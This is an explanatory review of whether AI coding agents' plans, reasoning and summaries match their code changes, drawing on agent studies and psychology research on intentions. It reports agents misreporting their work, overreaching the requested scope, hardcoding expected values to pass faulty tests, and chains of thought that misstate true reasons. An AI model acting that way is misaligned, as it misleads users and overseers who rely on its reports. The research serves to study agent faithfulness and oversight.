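# Do AI coding agents' stated intentions predict their code changes? Evidence from agents and from research on human self-reports

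## What coding agents say and what they change

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to change software on a user's behalf. The model chooses which files to read, which commands to run and which lines to rewrite. It also writes plans, reasons for single steps and a final report on what it did. Researchers and developers increasingly compare these statements with the code that changed. The *stated intent* is what the agent writes, before acting, about what it will do or why. The *diff* is the record of which lines and files a change added, removed or altered. Many edits are so easy to predict that a match between the two is weak evidence of how the model reasoned.

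### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software that runs its tool calls and records what they did. A tool call is a structured request, such as one to run a shell command or edit a file. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the model receives a task and proposes a tool call, the harness executes it, and the model sees the result and decides what to do next.

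Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, describes a short session in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and reruns the tests, which pass. Its last reply is a one-line report of success, and the loop ends because that reply requests no tool. Larger tasks can take dozens of tool calls.

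On each pass, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. A plan is therefore both a forecast of the later edits and part of the input from which the model produces them. When a session approaches the limit of how much text the model can take in, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

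A *trajectory* is the full log of one run, including its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The diff only compares the project's files before the run with the files after the last action. If the agent adds a debugging line at step 5 and deletes it at step 9, the line appears in the trajectory but not in the diff.

### The statements in one run

A single run can contain five kinds of statement, and the agent has different evidence in front of it at each.

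| Statement | When the agent makes it | What it could see by then |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Usually before the first edit | The task and any files it has read, but no results of its own edits |
| Chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) | Before a reply or a tool call, throughout the run | The conversation up to that step |
| Reason attached to a tool call | Together with the call, before the harness runs it | The same, but not the call's result |
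| Commit message (the note stored with a change in the project's version history) | After the edits it describes | The edits, any test results and, on request, the diff |
| Final summary | In the last message | The run so far, less whatever the harness has dropped or condensed |

Plans differ in how much the agent knew when it wrote them. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The agent has therefore looked at the code before planning, unlike an agent that writes a plan straight after reading the task. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor before work starts, after which it is no longer purely the agent's statement.

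Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 plan files in ten of them. Of these files, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 had one on the files and locations to work on, and 40 had one on tests or other checks. The files and locations are the easiest part of a plan to compare with a diff, but only about half of the plans covered them. Most of the plan files (66 of the 85) came from one project, and the project records do not show whether an agent or a developer drafted a given plan.

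Some harnesses require stricter plans, such as the system in *Harness Handbook* (2026). Its planner must declare each edit's target file and action (modify, add or remove) so that software can check the declaration against the diff. In contrast, OpenAI tells developers using GPT-5.3-Codex to delete any prompt that asks for an upfront plan or status updates, because such prompts can make the model stop before the work is done. A missing plan may therefore be due to the prompt rather than the model.

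The chain of thought is harder to observe than it appears from the table. Bolin shows that a reasoning item in Codex consists of a readable summary and an encrypted part, and the harness passes both back on the next call. A person reading the log may therefore see only the summary while the model continues from the fuller text. The model can also lose that text, because OpenAI's interface discards reasoning items after a developer edits earlier parts of the conversation and after certain changes of model, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. If the agent then explains an earlier code change, it has to rely on the remaining messages and tool calls, roughly the same evidence that an outside reader of the log has.

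A coding agent's reason for a tool call may be optional or required. Claude Code can include a short description with a shell command. An example on docs.rs, a documentation site for code libraries, pairs the command `ls -la` with "List files in current directory". The harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built blocks a shell command until the model has declared a type and a reason. The model chooses the type from a list of seven, including collecting information, testing a hypothesis and making a lasting change, and writes the reason as free text of at least 20 characters.

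Chain of thought and tool-call reasons are *concurrent reports*, which the agent gives during the task. Final summaries and most commit messages are *retrospective reports*, given after the task is done. The agent has the most evidence at that point, but its reports are still sometimes wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of them. This is not an error rate for all summaries, because the sample includes only episodes in which a developer objected.

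### A running example

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever a line of input ends in a comma. The agent reads the report, looks at two files and announces that it will change `parser.py` to accept an empty last field and add a case to `tests/test_parser.py`. It says the parser expects a value after every comma. When the run ends, the diff shows that the agent made both changes but also edited `utils.py` and `config.yml`, which it had not mentioned.

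The two extra files may be justified. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as needed if the tests failed. Most of the runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 Python tasks based on real problem reports ("issues") on GitHub. The median model there changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. However, most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), and on average only 11% of the code blocks in an agent's change were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89% altered how the program behaved.

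The change to `utils.py`, which was missing from the plan, could therefore be a helper function that the fix needs or something nobody wanted. The agent may have discovered that it needed the helper only when a test failed halfway through, which the trajectory would show but the diff would not. In other cases, the agent clearly overreaches. In 10.20% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, it went beyond what the developer asked for, sometimes by adding infrastructure to a narrow task.

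### Three claims that a match may support

The two files that did match raise a different problem. People draw at least three conclusions from a match, and each conclusion needs its own evidence.

*Predictive validity* is how well a statement forecasts the behaviour it is about. A reader of the agent's announcement alone would have correctly expected edits to `parser.py` and `tests/test_parser.py`, but not the edits to `utils.py` and `config.yml`. A statement can have high predictive validity whatever its source, and even if it has no influence on the behaviour, just as a weather forecast can be accurate without affecting the weather.

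*Faithfulness* means that the stated reasons caused the behaviour. The agent said it would edit `parser.py` because the parser expects a value after every comma. That diagnosis may have led to the edit. Alternatively, this exact bug and its fix may have been in the training data, and the model may have reproduced the fix and supplied a diagnosis that fit it. The diff could be identical in both cases.

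*Privileged access* is knowledge of one's own processes that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Saying that the agent has it means that its announcement drew on information about its own workings that no one could have inferred from the bug report and the code.

An agent's announcement can have predictive validity without faithfulness or privileged access. Suppose a colleague reads the bug report and the list of files, but not the agent's announcement, and predicts that the agent will edit `parser.py` and its test file. If that prediction matches the diff as well as the announcement does, the announcement's accuracy is no evidence of faithfulness or privileged access, because the colleague's prediction didn't cause the edit and the colleague can't see inside the model.

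On the usual benchmarks, the colleague's job is not hard. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of the successful changes on SWE-bench Verified touched a test file, so a guess that the agent will touch one is usually right. More than 80% of the benchmark's tasks require edits to only one file, according to earlier work cited in *RepoMirage* (2026). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in several tasks the issue text contains the whole solution, including the files to change.

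Models can make such guesses too, without opening any files. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two older Claude models only the issue and the list of file names. The models named at least one of the files that human developers had changed in 82% to 84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 60% to 87% of tasks from other collections. Some of this accuracy probably comes from memory. When the researchers asked for every changed file, the score stayed at 73% to 76% on SWE-bench Verified but fell to between 18% and 44% elsewhere. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, found a similar gap when they gave models only the issue text. The models named a correct file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and up to 53% of the time in projects outside it. Both studies compared the guesses with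 the human fix, not with an agent's edits, so they show that the files to change are often easy to guess, but not how well an outsider's predictions would compare with the agent's own forecast.

A simple comparison also cannot establish faithfulness because an agent's explanation can fit its act without giving the true reason for it. The harness of Bobadilla and colleagues can catch a false description of an act, such as when a model declares a command read-only but the command changes a file. It has no comparable check on the free-text reason. The researchers ran two models on tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which no honest solution could pass. In 44 of the 49 runs where a model cheated, it openly disclosed the cheating in a stated reason. In one, for example, the model wrote of hardcoding the expected values to get the tests to pass. Such an admission is useful to anyone who supervises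 the agent, but it shows only that the description fits the act. Bobadilla and colleagues note that a chain of thought can misrepresent the true reason for an answer.

A stated reason can be faithful without involving privileged access. If a user rewrites the plan and the agent then follows it, the reasons in the plan may well have shaped the edit, but they did so as written instructions that anyone could read. Better evidence of privileged access would be a correct forecast that an outsider with the same files would not have made, such as announcing a change to `config.yml` when nothing in the task pointed to that file. In the running example, the agent announced the two files that were easy to predict and left out the two surprising ones. Its correct predictions therefore don't support a claim of privileged access, although the omissions don't prove that it lacked such access, since plans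 leave things out for many reasons.

Psychologists have tested all three claims in people: that intentions predict actions, that the reasons people give for their actions are the real ones, and that people know those reasons better than an observer does. In the best-known result on the second and third claims, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded in 1977 that people often explain their choices using plausible theories about causes rather than by observing the mental process behind them.

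## How a stated plan is scored against a code change

To test any of these claims on coding agents, researchers need a way to measure how well a stated plan matches a code change. They have compared lists of files, computed the similarity of two texts, had a second model describe the diff, and extracted decisions from an agent's prose. Each method can produce matches or mismatches that have little to do with the agent.

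### Overlap between announced and changed files

The simplest method treats the plan and the diff as two lists of files. In the running example, the agent said it would change two files, and it changed those two and two others, so two files appear on both lists. The usual scores differ only in what they divide this number by.

| Score | Divide the files on both lists by | Running example |
|---|---|---|
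| Follow-through | Files announced | 2/2 = 100% |
| Coverage | Files changed | 2/4 = 50% |
| Jaccard overlap | Files on either list | 2/4 = 50% |

*Follow-through* is the share of announced changes that the agent made, and *coverage* is the share of the agent's changes that it had announced. Jaccard overlap drops both when the agent skips a change it announced and when it makes one it didn't announce. If the agent had also announced a change to the README file but not made it, follow-through would fall to 2/3 and Jaccard overlap to 2/5, while coverage would stay at 2/4.

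Follow-through and coverage are each easy to inflate. An agent that lists every file in the project gets full coverage, and an agent that names only the one file it is sure to edit gets full follow-through. A common remedy is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.67 here. *Harness Handbook* reports all three under their usual names (precision, recall and F1), both for files and for symbols (named pieces of code such as functions). It compares plans with reference plans from two stronger models rather than with a diff, and the results depend on which model wrote the reference. On requests to modify Codex, 37.0% of the unaided planner's plans shared no file with the reference plan when Opus 4.8 wrote it, compared with 21.4% when GPT-5.5 did.

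Using the diff avoids that problem but leaves several others. One is how to count a renamed file. *Harness Handbook* treats a rename as one removal and one addition, while Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, count it as a change to one file. If the plan mentions only the old name, its coverage is 1/2 under the first rule and 1/1 under the second. Files that a tool regenerates automatically, such as bundled build output, also lower coverage when the plan omits them, and few agents would mention them.

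Some plans name no files. A promise to "clean up the related code" can't be scored until someone decides which files it refers to. Abubakar and colleagues recommend that tools give every plan file a section on files and locations by default, which would make plans easier to score. Agents also revise their plans, and the last version will usually match the code change better than the first, because the agent wrote it after making some of the edits.

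The biggest weakness of file overlap is that it doesn't measure what changed inside the file. If the agent said the parser would accept an empty last field, then edited `parser.py` to reject such lines with an error message, follow-through would still be 2/2. Typed declarations, in which the agent states both the kind of change and its location, catch some of these cases. A high overlap also needs to be compared with the *observer baseline*, the accuracy of an outsider who predicts the same edit without the agent's statement.

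### Similarity between a description and a diff

Text similarity can be computed for any statement, including one that names no files. Ogenrwot and Businge applied it to pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. Each has a title and a description, which the author usually writes after making the changes, so Ogenrwot and Businge scored retrospective reports. Their study covers 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people.

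The researchers first joined each title to its description and cleaned the diff, keeping only the text of the added and deleted lines. They then turned both texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and computed the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (d · c) / (|d| × |c|)

Here d is the vector for the description and c is the vector for the code change. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

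Ogenrwot and Businge built the vectors in two main ways. TF-IDF counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so texts score as more similar when they share words, especially rare ones. CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and English, produces vectors that are supposed to reflect meaning. Mean TF-IDF similarity was 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people, while mean CodeBERT similarity was 0.936 and 0.929. They take the high CodeBERT scores as a sign that agents' and people's descriptions both capture the meaning of the change even when the wording differs.

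To support that conclusion, they would also need to report how similar a description is to the *wrong* diff. Language models often place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a cosine close to 1. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured the cosine between randomly paired pieces of code. The mean ranged across layers from 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder, 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama. A score of 0.936 would be unremarkable for two unrelated programs in StarEncoder.

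Without further training, CodeBERT does badly at matching comments to code, a task closely related to scoring a description against a diff. In *Isotropy Matters* (2024), Diera, Galke and Scherp had models rank all the code in a test set by its cosine similarity to a comment. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right code always comes first and 0.1 if it always comes tenth. The untrained
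 CodeBERT scored between 0.000 and 0.011 across seven programming languages. After training on matched pairs of comments and code, it scored between 0.248 and 0.619 on the six languages with training data. Ogenrwot and Businge don't mention any such training, so their CodeBERT scores may be a very poor measure of whether a description fits its diff.

The remedy is to score each description against its own diff and several others, preferably of similar length and from the same project. If the right diffs averaged 0.936 and the wrong ones 0.930, the score would depend almost entirely on the model rather than the description. If the wrong diffs averaged 0.60 instead, 0.936 would be good evidence of a match. Similarly, a TF-IDF score of 0.12 could be informative if the wrong diffs averaged 0.02. A useful summary is how often the right diff scores higher than the wrong ones.

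Scoring also needs to control for length. In the 2026 study of code models, the similarity between English descriptions and code in a programming language closely tracked the length of programs in that language. The rank correlation was as high as 0.96 in one model, although StarEncoder showed little of this pattern. The agents' pull requests were generally smaller than the human ones, so length could explain some or all of the 0.007 gap between agents and people.

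The cleaning step also removes useful information. It deletes the file names at the top of each diff, so a description gets no credit for naming the right file unless the name also appears in a changed line. It deletes the plus and minus signs too, so adding a safety check and removing the same check produce identical text.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, used pull requests from the same dataset and found that agents scored higher than people on single commits (median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68) but lower on whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). However, the pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code, so an agent that misdescribes a change in both places could still score high.

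### Back-translation

For the commit-level score, Pham and Ghaleb had a model write a new commit message from the diff alone and compared it with the real one. This form of back-translation turns the code into English so that they can compare two texts of the same kind.

Meta uses a more elaborate version in its code review system, ARCTIC, which Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Code Review to Code Critique*. One model infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent, any plan, linked documents, and the change's title and summary. It doesn't receive the code. A second model receives the diff, but not the summary, test plan or agent's log, and lists what the change does. A third compares that list with the inferred intent and gives a "drift" score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100, which falls into one of five categories.

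The score counts requests the agent didn't fulfil and unrequested additions that are risky or clearly out of scope. In the running example, a helper function in `utils.py` that the fix needs wouldn't count, but an unexplained change to `config.yml` might. File overlap penalises both changes equally.

The researchers tested the system on 118 diffs that people had scored with the same rubric. It chose the same category as the human annotators in 64.4% of cases. Quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises a four-category error 16 times as much as a one-category error, was 0.907. Kappa was high because the system's errors were usually off by only one category. The system was good at recognising perfect alignment and major drift (F1 of 0.889 and 0.812) but poor at moderate and significant drift (0.341 and 0.409). The researchers had balanced the sample across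 the five categories. Kappa would probably be lower in everyday use, where most diffs may fall into two or three neighbouring categories.

The main limitation for comparing statements with edits is that drift is measured against the developer's intent, not the agent's. An agent that announces an unwanted rewrite of the parser and then carries it out has high drift, even though its follow-through is perfect. If it announces the rewrite but makes only the small fix the user wanted, it has low drift and poor follow-through.

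The inferred intent may also depend indirectly on the diff. Maddila and colleagues withhold the code from the first model to avoid circular reasoning, but still give it the title and summary. If the agent wrote these after editing, they describe what it did, and the inferred intent will fit the diff partly for that reason. A test of stated intent would need to use only what the agent wrote before its first edit.

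### Extracting the decision: the poker study

Every method so far assumes that the scorer has correctly identified what the agent said it would do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. The study uses poker because there are few possible actions and a computer can calculate a reasonable one for comparison. Language models played Texas Hold'em against each other in a simulator, and Wang checked whether they took the actions they stated.

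Wang extracted the model's stated decision in two ways. The first was a simple program that searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The second read a tag, a line on which the model had to write "DECISION" followed by fold, check, call or raise.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Decisions readable | Mismatch, tag | Decisions readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
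| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The free-text figures are so high because a model reasoning about a hand mentions several actions, and the program often picked one that the model had rejected. Anyone relying on the program would have concluded that Haiku acts against its stated decision about a quarter of the time.

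Parsing may not explain the whole drop. The width of Wang's confidence intervals implies about 200 free-text decisions for Haiku and about 1,900 tagged ones, so the two rates probably come from different decisions, many of them made under a different prompt. The tag also comes almost immediately before the action, and the model can just repeat it. A coding agent may make dozens of tool calls between its plan and its last edit, so it has far more opportunity to depart from the plan. We therefore shouldn't assume the low mismatch rate holds for coding plans, though the warning about free text still applies to them.

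Wang also tested an earlier link, from the model's reasoning to its stated decision. In a separate run of 150 hands, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning (equity), the pot odds, the rule it was applying and its decision before acting. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call, which equals the chance of winning at which a call breaks even. The rule, given in the prompt, was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

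Haiku gave complete answers for 1,928 decisions, and 62.1% of them matched the action that the rule gives when a simulation supplies the equity. Wang could analyse 653 of the errors:

- In 37.8%, the equity estimate was wrong by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, the estimate was reasonable but the decision didn't follow from the rule.
- The remaining 28.8% were borderline cases.

In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. Under the rule, Haiku clearly should have raised, but it called, saying its hand was only marginally strong. Of the 218 such misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious, a pattern that random arithmetic errors would not produce. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

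The bad estimates and borderline cases are mistakes about poker and don't show that the decision departed from the stated reasoning. Without them, Haiku misapplied the rule in 11.3% of its complete answers and didn't carry out its decision in 0.7% of cases. Most of the remaining failures still occurred between reasoning and decision. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its complete answers, so how often the decision departs from the reasoning varies with the model.

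In the running example, the corresponding links are between the agent's diagnosis of the bug and the edit it announces, and between the announced edit and the diff. File overlap measures only the second link.

### When the classifier decides the finding

Researchers often sort changes into categories, such as bug fixes and new features, before comparing them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used 5,303 commits to test whether agent-written code was modified for different reasons than human-written code. They found that the choice of classifier can determine the result.

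When keyword rules classified the modifications, the reasons for changing code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, differed significantly overall from the reasons for changing human code (p < 0.001). The rules labelled 30.6% of modifications to Devin's code as bug fixes, against 34.2% for human code. The overall difference disappeared when any of three language models was the classifier. A majority vote of the models labelled 23.3% of modifications to Devin's code as bug fixes, against 22.5% for human code.

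The models are more credible classifiers than the keyword rules. They agreed with 618 human labels at an ordinary kappa of 0.69 to 0.71, about the same as two people agreed with each other (0.68). The keyword rules reached only 0.38. They tend to label a commit as a bug fix whenever its message describes it as one. For example, a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" only restyled 128 lines of Devin's code. The rules labeled it a bug fix, while two of the three models labeled it an improvement to existing code.

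But the models also relied heavily on the message. When the researchers removed the diff and left only the message, the models agreed with the human labels just as well (0.68 to 0.74) and gave the same label as before for 85% to 88% of the commits. This reliance is fine for counting types of maintenance, but it would be a serious problem in a test of whether an agent's commit messages are true, because the labels would come largely from the messages being tested. Such a test should hide the message from the person or model labeling the code.

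### Correlations across tasks and within them

Some statements give a quantity, such as an estimate of how many lines an edit will take. The natural score is the correlation between estimated and actual size, but this can be almost perfect even if the estimates contain no information about the particular run. In the following invented example, an agent attempts three tasks three times each.

| Task | Lines announced in the three runs | Lines changed in the same runs |
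|---|---|---|
| Small | 8, 10, 12 | 11, 8, 11 |
| Medium | 45, 50, 55 | 52, 46, 52 |
| Large | 190, 200, 210 | 204, 192, 204 |

Across all nine runs, the correlation between announced and actual edit size is above 0.99. Within each task it is exactly zero, so runs with larger announced edits didn't tend to have larger actual ones. The agent can tell a small task from a large one, which anyone could do by reading the task descriptions.

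The appropriate correlation depends on the claim. A manager who wants to know how much code to expect can use the pooled correlation, since it measures predictive validity across the tasks they care about. A claim of privileged access needs at least the within-task correlation, because it is the only one of the two that requires the agent to anticipate something the task description doesn't reveal. To compute it, a researcher can run each task several times, subtract the task's average announced and actual sizes from the individual values, and correlate the differences.

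The survival data of Rahman and colleagues show the same effect in practice. They compared how long lines written by Devin and by people lasted before a later commit modified them, using a hazard ratio, which is below 1 if Devin's lines last longer. In the 31 projects that contained both kinds of code, the ratio was 0.624 when they pooled all the lines and 1.059 when they compared lines only within the same project. The estimate changed direction, but both results were too uncertain to rule out no difference.

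Repeated runs of one task also aren't independent evidence, and neither are lines from one project. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when they treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same project being related. Very large changes can also distort a pooled result. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, so an average over lines mostly reflected a handful of changes. A study of plans has the same problem if it pools all files and one run touches hundreds of them.

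### Unreliable scores

Scoring errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the things scored, with the rest being noise. If the errors in two scores are random and unrelated, the expected correlation is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

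Suppose the true correlation between how specific a plan is and how closely the agent follows it is 0.8. One judge scores specificity with a reliability of 0.7, and another scores adherence with a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or 0.60. Specificity will then appear to account for 36% of the variation in adherence instead of 64%. Researchers who know both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of their product, but any error in the reliabilities will carry over into the estimate.

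Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested a language model that judges whether agents stick to their plans. They ran the judge five times on each of 59 logs from a research agent. Agreement between the runs was 0.827 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge's scores correlated at 0.917 with human scores on the test set. It was less reliable at identifying specific errors. It caught 89% of the plan-adherence errors that human annotators had marked, but only 52% of the errors it flagged were on the annotators' list. The true precision is probably higher, because the annotators had missed some real errors. The researchers couldn't test the judge on their coding agent because its logs contained no explicit plans.

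Agreement between repeated runs only detects random noise. A judge that always scores long plans higher will do so on every run, so it will look very reliable. Different models can also share biases. The three classifiers that Rahman and colleagues used agreed with one another at 0.84, more than any of them agreed with people. Shared errors can raise a correlation. If one judge scores both the plan and the edit, and gives longer ones higher scores, the two scores will be related whether or not the agent followed its plan.

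Noise can also create an apparent improvement. Maddila and colleagues looked at 193 changes whose first version had a drift score above 25, and found that the next version scored 11.82 points lower on average. Some of that drop would be expected even if the code hadn't changed, because some of the first scores were probably too high by chance and would tend to be lower when measured again. Drift fell by 5.76 points more among developers who could see the score than among those who couldn't. Selecting for high scores doesn't explain this difference, because the same cutoff applied to both groups. However, developers chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, so those who saw it may have been more careful to begin with.

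## How well people's intentions predict their behaviour

Psychologists have compared people's statements with their later behaviour since the 1930s. In the early studies, statements predicted behaviour poorly. Predictions improved when researchers began to measure both in the same terms, but a large gap between statements and behaviour remains.

### Early doubts

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, but only one of the 251 establishments they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same hotels and restaurants to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not.

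According to Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, LaPiere was warning researchers not to assume that an answer on a questionnaire tells them how someone will act in a specific situation. This is a narrower point than the one many later writers took from his study, which they treated as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, while the staff met two particular people travelling with a white American. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk either.

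In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes (people's overall evaluations of something) and behaviour, on topics ranging from ethnic groups to jobs and breastfeeding. According to a textbook chapter by Frymier, some correlations were as high as 0.60 and others were close to zero, but most were quite low. Another review, *Attitudes and behavior*, was less pessimistic. It concluded that most studies found a real link, though one too weak for researchers to use attitudes as a substitute for measuring behaviour. In 1995, *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* by Kraus combined 88 studies and found a moderate mean correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and future behaviour.

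### The compatibility principle

Part of the problem was that researchers often asked about one thing and measured another. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) described attitudes and behaviours by four elements: action, target, context and time. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes were strongly related to behaviour only when at least the action and target matched. This became known as the compatibility principle, and it also applies to intentions. For example, the US National Cancer Institute says that an intention to drive safely may not predict whether someone wears a seat belt. The table compares that intention with a more specific one.

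| Element | "I intend to drive safely" | "I intend to wear a seat belt on my drive to work next week" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Anything that counts as safe driving | Wearing |
| Target | Not stated | A seat belt |
| Context | Not stated | The drive to work |
| Time | Not stated | Next week |

Suppose a researcher records whether a driver wears a seat belt on the way to work next week. A driver who keeps to the speed limit but leaves the belt off has broken an intention to wear it, but has arguably kept an intention to drive safely. If the researcher had asked only about safe driving, the mismatch would come more from the broad question than from the driver not doing what they intended.

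Under this principle, a broad intention can also predict behaviour well if the researcher compares it with an equally broad measure, such as an index of speeding, phone use and seat belt use. But specific statements can be trivial. "I am about to fasten my seat belt" is almost always true because it comes a second before the act, much like the decision tag in Wang's poker study.

### The size of the gap

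An intention is a person's decision or self-instruction to act, so it should be more closely related to behaviour than an attitude is. Paschal Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between an intention and later behaviour was 0.53 (Sheeran and Webb, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, 2016), so intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour (McDermott, 2016).

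Most of the errors come from people who intend to act but don't. Across a range of health behaviours, Sheeran found that about half of the people who intended to act did not, whereas a median of 93% of those who didn't intend to act did not do so. To see how this fits with the correlation, imagine 100 people who intend to exercise and 100 who don't. About 50 of the first group and 7 of the second will exercise, which gives a correlation of 0.48. In the terms used for coding plans, follow-through is 50% and coverage is 88%, because 50 of the 57 people who exercised had intended to.

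A newer review, *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), found a somewhat weaker link, with an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. In 239 studies that also measured past behaviour, the correlation was 0.22 after controlling for it. Past behaviour serves as an observer baseline here, since an outsider with a record of it can predict future behaviour without asking about intentions. Intentions still add information, but they account for only about 5% of the variation that past behaviour leaves unexplained. This may be an underestimate, because researchers usually measure past and future behaviour in the same way, which can make the two look more closely related than they are.

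### What experiments add

These correlations don't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who has gone to the same gym for years will probably intend to go next week and will probably go, but the habit may explain both. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to a treatment that changes their intentions and compare their later behaviour with a control group's. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in habits, money and free time, so a difference in behaviour must come from the treatment or chance.

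Conner and Norman describe one such experiment on binge drinking. About a month before starting university, some students received persuasive messages and others did not. Those who received the messages had weaker intentions to binge drink, and over their first six months at university they reported drinking less alcohol and binge drinking less often.

In *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which a treatment had significantly changed intentions. Two later reviews applied the same approach to narrower sets of behaviours. The effect sizes below (d) are differences between the treated and control groups, in standard deviations.

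| Review | Experiments | Behaviour | Effect on intention | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Various | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau (2012) | 11 | Physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott | 25 | Physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Behaviour changed in all three reviews, which is good evidence that intentions have some causal influence, though it is harder to say how much. In the first row, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.53 were entirely causal, we would expect that to shift behaviour by about 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35, which is almost exactly what the experiments found. Prestwich (2015) nevertheless takes this row to mean that people have less intentional control over their behaviour than the correlational studies had suggested.

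A better reason for caution comes from 15 other experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined. Their treatments barely changed intentions (0.07 standard deviations), but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some treatments must therefore work partly by other routes, such as by making people more confident in their ability to act. The main 47 experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than these 15 did, and behaviour by 0.16 more. That is about 0.27 standard deviations of behaviour for each standard deviation of intention, roughly half of what the correlation implies. The estimate is crude, because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

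### When intentions predict better

An intention can guide an action only if the person still holds it when the time comes to act. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 among people with relatively unstable ones. Sheeran and Webb report that people who feel certain of their intentions, or who expect to regret not acting, are more likely to follow through, largely because their intentions change less.

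Intentions are more likely to change over longer periods. In Webb and Sheeran's review, changing an intention had a larger effect on behaviour when the follow-up came within 11.5 weeks. But stable intentions to eat healthily still predicted changes in diet six years later. People can also forget to act on an intention. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of participants forgot after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided.

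How much control people have over an act also affects how well their intentions predict it, particularly when the act takes several steps. *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation* (Davidson and Jaccard, 1979) suggested that the steps a person must complete before a behaviour can occur affect how well attitudes predict it. A person with a 90% chance of completing each step of a five-step task will finish it only 59% of the time. This may be why intentions explain only about 16% of the variation in cancer screening, according to the National Cancer Institute.

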